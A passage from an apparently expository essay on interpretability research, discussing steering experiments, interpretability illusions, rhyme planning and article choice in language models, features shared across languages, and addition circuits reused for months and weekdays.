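One way to check is to compare an intervention with the change that a different prompt would cause. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes this comparison for steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activity, and describes the immediate shift as unnatural when it departs from the matched natural one. The researchers also tried subtracting the added vector at later layers, and this removed the effect until late in the network. If the model had quickly drawn a conclusion from the new state, the conclusion should have survived when that state was removed. The study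 covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked there, so it gives a reason to run the same checks on the Dallas swap but doesn't establish what they would find. Researchers could, for instance, remove the California features' contribution once "say Sacramento" is active and see whether the answer stays the same.

The Jacobian lens allows a gentler kind of swap. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes measuring the model's activity along the directions for two words, then exchanging the two values and leaving everything else unchanged. If the activity is 3 along "France" and 0.5 along "China", it becomes 0.5 and 3. Researchers don't have to choose an arbitrary strength, because both values come from the model itself. However, the lens selects its directions by their effect on the model's output, so they are less independent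 of that output than transcoder features are.

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a subtler way that effects on output can mislead. Suppose the model's activity has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on ordinary prompts, but a negative value would make the model output "Sacramento". The activity is (1, 0) on the Dallas prompt and (−1, 0) on the Oakland prompt. Exchanging the whole vector would not change the output, because the prompts differ only in the unused first coordinate.

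Now suppose that researchers patch only the direction halfway between the two coordinates, v = (1, 1)/√2. Along v, the Dallas activity measures 1/√2 and the Oakland activity −1/√2. Giving the Dallas activity the Oakland value produces

(1, 0) − (2/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

and the model answers "Sacramento". The experiment appears to have found the model's representation of the state. In fact it has used a coordinate that carries information but has no effect to operate another that has an effect but is normally dormant.

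Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of such an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions. Both groups accept the arithmetic but disagree about how often the problem arises and whether "illusion" is the right word for it.

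This problem affects transcoder features less than directions that researchers choose because they change the answer. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of the MLP layers on ordinary text, so it is unlikely to learn a direction that is dormant on such text. The California features were also active on the Oakland prompt before researchers injected them into other prompts. But researchers still search for the layers and strengths at which an intervention works, which reintroduces some selection by outcome. An intervention can also work when the proposed mechanism is missing. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated Anthropic's poetry experiments on open models and obtained an effect curve of the same shape, but did not find the features that were supposed to produce it.

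For the Dallas question, the most convincing swap would set the Texas features to zero and give the California features the same activations they have on the Oakland prompt. If Claude still answered "Austin", that wouldn't show that the features have no effect, since the word "Dallas" would still support "Austin" through other paths in the model. But the score for "Sacramento" should rise, and the size of that rise would be a better measure of the features' normal role than an answer obtained with much higher activations.

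## Features for words not yet written

The Texas features in the Dallas graph may partly prepare the model to write "Texas" as the next word. Planning is a clearer case. Suppose a "rabbit" feature becomes active at the end of a line of verse that doesn't mention rabbits, and the model writes "rabbit" only at the end of the next line. The feature can't be detecting a word in the text or preparing the model to write the very next word. If it also affects the words in between, the model is using it somewhat as a person uses a premise, to work out what else to write.

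A good couplet alone isn't evidence that a model plans its rhymes, because the model could also improvise, writing the second line word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the subject jointly promoting the last word. That would be another case of the additive system, since "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and also fits the subject, carrots.

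### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found an important part of it on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features there for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features had positive edges to "say rabbit" features on the last token before the rhyme.

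To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The planning features were also active only there, so the model has to use attention to carry the plan to any later token that depends on it.

The plan also affected the middle of the line. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude used wording that suited "habit" instead. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

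Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. After a first line about moonlight, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it brings in a meadow, which makes "green" a natural ending. Other examples are less convincing. A poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing before "green" leads up to it.

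The 70% figure measures the effect of injections, not how often Claude plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the transcoder missed these features or Claude didn't plan. Éric Jacopin notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strong the injections were.

### Two conditions for planning

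Being able to read a future word from a model's internal activity doesn't establish that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. One could probably predict many of its later outputs from its current state, but the task requires no planning. They therefore define planning by its effects. Given an input of n tokens, a model plans if it has a representation of a token or concept t that meets two conditions:

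- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k > 1.
- Backward planning: the representation causes the model to produce a context that suits t.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an Austin feature may be active at "Texas" and later cause the model to write "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

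Backward planning matters more for inferential role. A state that only produces a word several tokens later could be a delayed version of what Sellars called an exit from the language game. In backward planning, the state also affects other words in ways that depend on which word the model has planned.

### "An" before "accountant"

The shortest backward plan covers one word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the profession. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 such descriptions. They scored the two articles separately because a model that always wrote "a" would be right on 353 of the descriptions, or 77%. Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest models never wrote "an", while the largest wrote it in over 80% of the cases where it was correct.

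Smaller models can fail even when they find the answer. In a similar task about how many animals were left, they could do the subtraction but wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, "accountant" features promote features for saying that word, which promote "say a/an" features. Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero in examples a model had got right, and the correct article became less likely. In examples a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Multiplying random features did not help. Almost all of these effects were on "an". The models write "a" by default, so they need planning features mainly to produce "an". The interventions also affected the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, though these often had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

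Much of the "accountant" feature's influence on "an" passes through other features, probably those for "say a/an". Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation that the feature raises the score of "an" directly, as a fixed association between two words might. They changed the planning features while holding all other features constant, so that only direct effects remained. These effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features hurt as often as it helped. Hanna and Ameisen also respond to the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. They reply that the model also has to choose the verb in "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is much less plausible.

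A longer chain of associations is still possible, because "an" comes before "accountant" so often that a model could learn to link the two without using the rule for articles. Adding an adjective can test this. The article depends on the word right after it, so one writes "an accountant" but "a good accountant". If the model uses the rule and the prompt requires the adjective "good", the "accountant" feature should no longer raise the score of "an" relative to "a". If the model only adds up associations, the feature would raise it by the same amount as before.

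Maar and colleagues found that article choice depended on the planned answer in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 20 ordered pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". For each pair they computed a steering vector from the model's activity h at the question mark:

v = 1.5 × (average h for "whale" questions − average h for "elephant" questions)

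Adding the vector v at the question mark of an "elephant" question made the model answer "whale" more often and write "an" less often. This evidence is broader than Hanna and Ameisen's but harder to interpret, because v contains whatever distinguishes the two sets of questions. That could include a tendency to write "a", in which case the article would change even without a plan for "whale".

### Couplets in open models

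Planning a whole line seems to be much harder. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, and the largest produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs suggest that it begins the second line with little planning. Features that register the approaching end of that line then make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve features there for the sound it has to match.

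The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted the rhyme features from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which satisfies the condition for forward planning. To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, and asked the steered model to complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. Without steering, the model returned to the old rhyme in nearly 60% of the lines written for the new one. The words in the middle of these lines had changed, but the changes did little to make the new rhyme more likely.

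Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer models in the middle of children's stories, the larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the feature's word. Only a few outputs were coherent and contained the word in a context adapted to it.

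Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about couplets. They steered models between ten families of rhymes, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and then tested for backward planning. They took a second line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the last word, and had the model supply a new last word. If it chose an "-ick" word more often than chance, the rest of the line must have been leading to that rhyme. All the models passed this test. Lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

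The results are compatible because the regeneration test is more sensitive. It detects whether a line makes its rhyme at all more likely when nothing else in the prompt does. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering already pushes the model towards the new rhyme, and the test measures whether a line written for that rhyme makes it more likely than a line written for a different one does. Preparation in the last two or three words could show up in the regeneration test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's. Many of Maar and colleagues' examples show this kind of preparation. After "And stood for years, enduring", the original continuation is "every trick" and the steered one is "sun and rain". In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets, and these heads mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

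Subject matter could also inflate the regeneration scores. A line about the night is likely to be followed by one about stars, which can easily end in "light" even if the model has no plan to rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, but a steering vector averaged over many lines ending in "pain" or "rain" may still reflect a mood as well as a sound. Jacopin also found that the length of such vectors varied from 4 to 116 in three models, so multiplying them all by 1.5 disturbs some models much more than others and makes the models harder to compare.

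### The rhyming word and the line break

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because the second line has to rhyme with that word. If an intervention makes a model treat "fright" as "fear", it has changed a premise, and the model will rhyme with "fear" even if it improvises. A line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information a model uses from that position must have come from elsewhere.

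Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models from three families. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the rhyming word from the model's activity at the line break. In all three families, larger models had a clearer signal there. They then replaced the activity at one position with activity from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word. Most of the five word pairs were near-synonyms, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain", so the poem's subject barely changed and a switch to the other rhyme must have come from the sound. The percentages below are the share of lines that took the other rhyme when they replaced the activity in every layer.

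| Model | Replaced at the rhyming word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from the rhyming word to the line break around layer 30. Replacing a single layer at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. Most of the effect in Gemma depends on five attention heads that bring information from the rhyming word. Replacing only what those heads carried changed the rhyme in 57% of lines.

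The largest Qwen and Llama models also have information about the rhyme at the line break, but they hardly use it. Finding that information with a probe is therefore poor evidence that a model is planning. Even Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the line break. It failed only when they also blocked attention to the rhyming word.

It is also unclear what Gemma stores there. The experiment shows that Gemma uses a sound, such as the "-ear" of "fear", but not that it has already chosen a word with that sound, as Claude appears to have chosen "rabbit". Ma and Rui also supplied the first few words of the second line and measured only the final rhyme, so their results concern forward planning.

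### The line break in small models

Jacopin ran Anthropic's steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, cross-layer transcoder and rhyme. He divided the original result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there. The first claim by itself is compatible with improvisation.

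In each of the seven combinations, the intervention worked at only one position. This was the final token of the prompt, directly before the missing rhyme, in six of them and one token earlier in the other. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. In a wider analysis of 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected feature, from three transcoders, the intervention had a detectable effect in 247 pairs, always at the final token. Random features also tended to have their largest effect there, though it was much weaker. The position therefore mostly reflects where a feature has the most direct influence on the next word.

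Since these prompts stopped just before the rhyme, the models had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore had them write the whole last line and intervened at the line break before it. He used three of the seven combinations and added a fourth, which paired Gemma 2 2B with a larger transcoder. In Gemma 2 2B with the smaller transcoder, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the injection did not affect the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", kept the original rhyme with "about". The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but the difference was no longer significant once he excluded lines ending in "around" itself. He also checked all the features active at the line break on one prompt for each of the original seven combinations. Features that promoted the upcoming rhyme were no more common there than in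 the middle of a line.

A plan might still exist in a form that the transcoders don't capture. To test this, Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. In Gemma 2 2B, he replaced the model's entire state at the line break after that word, in every layer, with its state from the other poem. The model then used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), though the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The two states differed measurably, so the state at the line break carried some information about the rhyming word, but that information had little or no effect on the rhyme the model used.

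Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition, not a refutation. By his estimate, his models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and his transcoders have 10 to 2,000 times fewer features than Anthropic's. Anthropic traced features back from a completed line, but he had to search for features that promote rhyming words, which favours features for saying a word over features for planning one. The replacement experiment avoids the problems with transcoders and feature selection, but only in one model. He considers improvisation the simplest explanation for these models, but says this is an inference from absence.

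Ma and Rui's results support his caution, since a similar replacement in a much larger Gemma model changed the rhyme in most lines. But Llama 3.1 70B behaved like the small models at the line break, so size can't be the only factor, and architecture or training presumably matters too. Large language models therefore don't all plan a rhyme at the line break. The evidence that Claude plans a particular word there comes only from Anthropic.

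### A rabbit, a word or an instruction

Even if Claude plans as Lindsey and colleagues describe, it isn't clear what its "rabbit" feature represents. It could be a concept of the animal, which would support inferences about what rabbits eat and how they move. It could represent the word, which has two syllables and rhymes with "habit". Or it could be an instruction to say "rabbit" at the end of the line, with no further content.

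Rhyming and choosing between "a" and "an" require information about words. "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" because of how the word sounds, not because of anything about the animal. "Attorney" takes "an" and "lawyer" takes "a", although both can refer to the same person. A concept of the thing could start the process, but some later state has to carry information about the word.

Some evidence suggests that planning features are more than instructions to write a word. Claude has separate "say rabbit" features that receive input from the planning features, and Qwen-3 has a similar sequence. Hanna and Ameisen also report that their planning features seem to represent the word in general, not only when it is being planned. Jacopin's "around" feature behaves much more like an instruction. When he injected it at a line break, Gemma 2 2B almost always wrote the word immediately, whereas in the examples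 from Claude the injected word comes at the end of the line.

The evidence is more mixed on whether the features represent words or things. The "green" feature is also active on misspellings of "green", so it isn't tied to one string of letters, but it could represent the word or the colour. After one of the "rabbit" injections that Lindsey and colleagues list as successful, the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare". "Hare" sounds nothing like "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents something about the animal. But the two words also occur in similar texts, so an association between them could have the same effect. In Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish task, the model had to choose "el" before "pulpo", the word for octopus, and the planning features were active on the English word. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the model needs further information to choose the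 article.

A feature may also play more than one of these roles. When Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 promote saying "9", but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Which effect prevails depends on the rest of the expression. A "rabbit" feature might promote the word in one context and support a conclusion about rabbits in another. Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it promoted the planned word or if the word appeared in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They changed all such features together, so their interventions can't separate these roles.

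More specific tests could distinguish the three readings. The table gives what each would predict.

| Test | Concept of the thing | Representation of the word | Instruction to say the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan "bat" in a poem about caves and in one about baseball | different features | same feature | same feature |
| Plan "lawyer" in one sentence and "attorney" in another | same feature | different features | different features |
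| Describe a rabbit without naming it or asking for its name | active | inactive | inactive |

The "bat" and "lawyer" tests depend on the quality of the transcoder, which may split one state of the model into several features. Interventions would help check whether it has. If the two "bat" features represent different things, swapping them should change the middle of the line, for example from flying to swinging.

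A stricter test would use the feature in questions whose answers don't include the planned word. Suppose a prompt describes a rabbit without naming it, then asks either how many legs the animal has or how many syllables its name has. The answers are four and two for a rabbit, and two and four for a budgerigar. Replacing the "rabbit" feature with a "budgerigar" feature should therefore change the answers in opposite directions. If only the number of legs changes, the feature represents the animal, and if only the number of syllables changes, it represents the word. If the feature is just an instruction to say the word, the replacement would make the model more likely to say "budgerigar" but change neither number. If both answers change correctly, the model can get from the animal to its name or from the name to the animal. As in the seasons test, a sum of associations can't produce such opposite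 changes.

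## Features shared across languages and tasks

A feature that represents the English word "rabbit" should be inactive when a model reads the French equivalent, "lapin", while a feature that represents the animal should be active. Translation is a convenient way to test whether a feature is independent of wording, because it changes nearly every word but keeps the premises and the conclusion. Changing the task tests whether the feature can be recombined with others, because it then has to contribute to a different conclusion.

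A feature recurs if it is active in two contexts, but its role recurs only if it also has corresponding causes and effects in both. The effects can correspond without being identical. For example, a feature that raises the score of "large" in English should raise the score of "grand" in French, and a Texas feature should raise the score of "Austin" or "Houston" depending on the question. Researchers can easily count active features over thousands of texts, but they need graphs or interventions to compare roles.

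### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs have the same general layout. Features for smallness and for opposites lead to "say large" features, while other features respond to the language of the prompt and determine whether the answer is "large", "grand" or "大".

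Of the 27 features in the parts of the graphs that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 active features had too little influence on the answer in at least one language to survive pruning. Pruning uses a cut-off, so a small difference in influence can remove a feature. Still, counting the features active on all three prompts overstates how much the three circuits have in common.

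The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- Operation: they inhibited the antonym features and injected synonym features from an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt.
- Operand: on the word "small", "petit" or "小", they replaced features for size with features for temperature from an English prompt about "hot". Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
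- Language: they replaced the early features that register the language, such as those for a French opening quotation mark. Claude gave the same answer in the new language.

English features thus had the right effects in French and Chinese, so their roles, as well as their activity, recur to some extent across languages. However, the operation swap needed about six times the activation that the synonym features had on their own prompt. The answer changed at about four times that activation in all three languages, which suggests that the features are about equally well connected to the rest of the circuit in each.

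A sum of associations can explain the change of language. If "grand" gets support from features for largeness and from features for French, replacing French with Chinese makes "大" the top answer. The change of operation is more interesting, because opposites and synonyms can have the same structure as the seasons questions. "Large" is the opposite of "small" and a synonym of "big", while "little" is a synonym of "small" and the opposite of "big". Let D(x) be the amount by which x goes more strongly with "large" than with "little", and let E(r) be the same quantity for the relations. An additive system would need

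D(small) + E(opposite) > 0 and D(small) + E(synonym) < 0,

D(big) + E(opposite) < 0 and D(big) + E(synonym) > 0.

The upper line requires E(opposite) to be greater than E(synonym), and the lower line requires the reverse. Lindsey and colleagues ran the operation swap only on "small", so a sum can still explain their result. The swap should also be run on "big". If Claude uses the relation, the same swap should move the answer towards "little" for "small" and towards "large" for "big". A sum could not produce both results, though a table of stored word pairs could.

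Claude may do more than add here, because the antonym features seem to influence "say large" by changing where attention heads attend. Attention multiplies information from one token by information from another, so the effect of "opposite" could depend on the word it applies to, as the effect of a relation should. But attribution graphs freeze attention, so they omit the step where an inference would differ from an association. Lindsey and colleagues describe this case as a kind of counterexample to their method.

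### Measuring overlap between languages

To find out whether such sharing is common, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and compared it with the set for its translation:

overlap = features active in both / features active in either

Suppose an English paragraph activates 300 features in some layer, its French translation activates 280, and 200 are active in both. The overlap is 200 / (300 + 280 − 200), or about 0.53. If an unrelated French paragraph also activates 280 features but shares only 100 with the English one, the overlap is 100/480, or about 0.21. The difference between the two figures is what matters, because some features are active on almost any text.

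Overlap was low in the first and last layers and much higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which don't share its script. This is consistent with a network that converts words in a particular language into a shared representation, computes with it, and then converts the result back into words.

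The measure does not capture inferential roles, and it may not isolate shared meaning either. Two paragraphs about kidney disease could share many features for medical writing even if they make opposite claims. Comparison with other paragraphs on the same topic would be a stricter test than comparison with unrelated ones.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, asked whether a model has to be trained mostly on English to develop shared features. They trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. One further model had no English at all. For each transcoder feature they computed the share p of its activity that fell in each language, and from these shares a score:

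H = −(sum of p log p over the five languages) / log 5

A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one active in a single language scores 0. In the 12-layer models, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output for every mixture. The model without English showed the same pattern.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that models share features across languages in their middle layers because of the architecture, not because English dominates the training data. The model trained without English is good evidence that English dominance is not the cause. The evidence for the architecture is weaker, because their four-layer models did not show sharing rise and then fall across the layers. Every training mixture also consisted of human languages that describe much the same world, so the sharing could come from the texts.

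Their interventions mostly concern the choice of output language. A few features in the last layers are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Replacing one language's features with another's made the right word in the new language considerably more likely, but making it the most likely word usually required further changes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied grammar and found evidence that models use the same circuit for grammatical processes that English and Chinese share.

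Models nevertheless handle English differently from other languages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct connections to English words, while answers in other languages depend more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. Harrasse and colleagues found that dominant languages had fewer of the features that are active on most tokens, as one would expect if English were the default and needed no special signal.

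The Jacobian lens, which labels states by the words they make a model more likely to say, gives a related result in a newer model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small). Before it answered 大 (big), the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 (long). The English labels don't establish that the model works in English and then translates. The lens can only label a state with a word, so a state that serves every language could get an English label just because it leads most readily to English words.

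### Could translations share an association?

The sceptic has a good explanation for shared features that does not require inference. "Small" and "petit" occur in similar contexts because people who write in English and French describe similar things. Names, numerals and bilingual passages also connect the two languages. A network with limited capacity that has to predict text in both could save space by using one unit for both words.

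The same explanation applies to the links between features. Writers use "small" and "large" in much the same sentences, and French writers do the same with "petit" and "grand". A network could therefore learn one link between smallness and largeness and use it in every language. That link would not depend on wording, but it would still be an association.

A study of a translation model supplies some of the geometry behind this. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, examined how Meta's NLLB-200 model represents 101 basic concepts, such as body parts and natural phenomena, in 135 languages. He described the vector for concept c in language ℓ as a sum:

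e(c, ℓ) = overall average + concept part + language part + remainder

For words presented alone, the concept part accounted for 44.7% of the variation and the language part for 25.7%. For words placed in one fixed English sentence, the figures were 64.4% and 3.8%. Subtracting the language part made translations of the same word easier to distinguish from other words. If Claude's vectors are similar to these, it isn't surprising that researchers can change the language and keep the rest.

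Mathewson also found that two concepts lie closer together if many languages use one word for both, as Russian uses "ruka" for hand and arm. This held even when he excluded words with the same or related forms. An associative account predicts this, because a word with two meanings links the contexts of both. But languages may use one word for hand and arm because people see them as closely connected, so the finding fits either account. Mathewson measured distances and did not intervene on the model, so his study can't show how the model uses this closeness.

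Harrasse and colleagues describe one circuit that is harder to reconcile with the view that features are concepts. In a model trained on equal amounts of each language, features linked the Arabic word "qalb", meaning heart, with its older sense of change or transformation. The researchers present this as the model recovering etymology. It looks more like a connection through the word's form than through the concept of a heart, since nothing about hearts as such leads to transformation.

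Ruling out a shared association requires cases in which an item's effect reverses when it is paired with a different item, and arithmetic has many such cases.

### One addition feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup table feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements. The earlier measurement periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and a new one began at minute 6, so Claude predicted that it would end at minute 45. The feature was active just before that number.

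The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a list of references, just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year can be found by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, which gives 1995. The graph contained five features that the researchers had already seen in simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

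Claude could have copied the year from another 1995 article cited in the passage, but copying doesn't explain why exchanging two addition features changes the last digit to 8. Similarity of context is also an unlikely explanation, because the measurements and the references have hardly any vocabulary in common. In both, a number ending in 5 comes next, but that isn't enough to activate the feature, which responds to 6 and 9 but not to every pair of digits whose sum ends in 5.

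The feature for adding 6 and 9 is one of the best examples of a recurring role, because in each case it responds to the same two digits and supports the same conclusion. But the role is narrow. The feature corresponds to one entry in the addition table that children memorise, and Claude needs other features for other pairs. Before it can use any of them, Claude also has to work out that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this. That ability is much closer to a concept of addition than the feature for 6 and 9 is.

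Claude needs more flexibility to handle a sum inside a longer calculation. In "(4 + 5) * 3", it uses 9 as an intermediate step toward 27, and features that respond to the type of expression help activate the path for this use. The features for 4 + 5 therefore have different consequences depending on which other features are active, as conceptual content requires. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph for this calculation suggestive of a general strategy for reusing circuits.

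The Jacobian lens shows a longer chain of steps in Claude Opus 4.5. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the value 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 about eight layers later (with the model's depth scaled from 0 to 100), and 49 only in the final layers. When the researchers replaced activity at different depths, they found that each value affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown it.

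### Adding months with the neurons for numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed case of reuse across tasks. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, but Llama does not get its answer by moving six places around it. The circle is present when the model reads the name of the month. Where the model produces its answer, a circle appears reliably only several layers after the addition.

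To show this, the researchers looked for the part of the model's activity that carries the result in each task, then moved its contents from one task to the other. Inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and inserting the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made it answer "14". In the second direction, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, and the inserted activity never made it name a month.

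Feucht and colleagues ran the search separately for each task and did not train it to find results that transfer between months and plain numbers. The transfer is therefore independent evidence that the tasks share a format. This helps answer the objection that the search may have found an artificial route to the answer, because it selects a part of the model's activity for the effect of changing it.

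Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced it only to 86%. The neurons the researchers identified as important for months and weekdays were all among the 28. One of them responds the same way to seven months after June and seven hours after 06:00, since both require 6 + 7.

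The neurons fall into groups, each of which represents the sum n as an angle that repeats with a certain period T:

angle = 360° × n / T

With a period of 10, the sum 14 has an angle of 144°, the same as 4 or 24. With a period of 5, its angle is 288°, and with a period of 2 it is 0°, as it is for every even number. The groups use periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and their angles together identify one number. These periods suit decimal numbers and don't include 12, which would suit months.

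The group with a period of 2 is especially relevant to the dispute about associations. An even number gives an even sum when added to an even number, and an odd sum when added to an odd number. An odd number does the opposite. These four cases have the same structure as the seasons questions, so no sum of associations gets them all right. Llama has two neurons that respond to combinations of odd and even numbers. When the researchers switched off only these two, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it, which have the wrong parity.

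Multiplication within the neurons makes this possible. Each neuron in this type of model multiplies two values computed from its input, and in the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from each of the two numbers. If both values were +1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one, their product would be +1 for every even sum and −1 for every odd sum. The actual neurons are less tidy, but what one number contributes still depends on the other. The neurons are also unlikely to store a table of whole answers, because so few of them affect so many different sums.

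The conversion from 14 to February is less impressive. Llama is surprisingly bad at explicit questions about remainders after division by 12, so it may rely on a stored list in which 13 goes with January and 14 with February. Feucht and colleagues did not study this step. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, moving the result into an ordinary sum still produced the right total 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month.

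The study covers one model and only questions that require addition. It does not include subtraction questions, such as which month is four months before July. Those would test whether the model can combine the same state for July with "before" as well as "after", and would in effect be a larger version of the seasons test.

### One representation for many questions

Months and numbers share an operation, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines the reverse case, whether one representation can serve many operations. It draws on global workspace theory, an account of the human brain in which most processing is specialised and isolated, but a few contents enter a shared workspace where many processes can use them. The paper proposes that states visible through the Jacobian lens play a similar role in Claude.

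To test this, the researchers swapped the lens directions for two countries, months, animals or number words, using the same swap whatever the question asked about them. The 192 trials covered 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The answer that fit the substitute became the most likely one in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 trials (53%) when the swap was made at double strength. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words.

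Those rates are well below what we would expect if every process could use the same representation. Failures were most common where the original item was only weakly present in the lens, so the exchange may have missed the state the model was using. For number words, the researchers suggest either that the model handles small numbers elsewhere or that its states for numbers don't align with the words. Feucht and colleagues' results on Llama make both possibilities credible, since that model represents sums as angles.

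The successes are stronger evidence than separate feature swaps because the same change works for several questions, but they don't rule out the additive reading.

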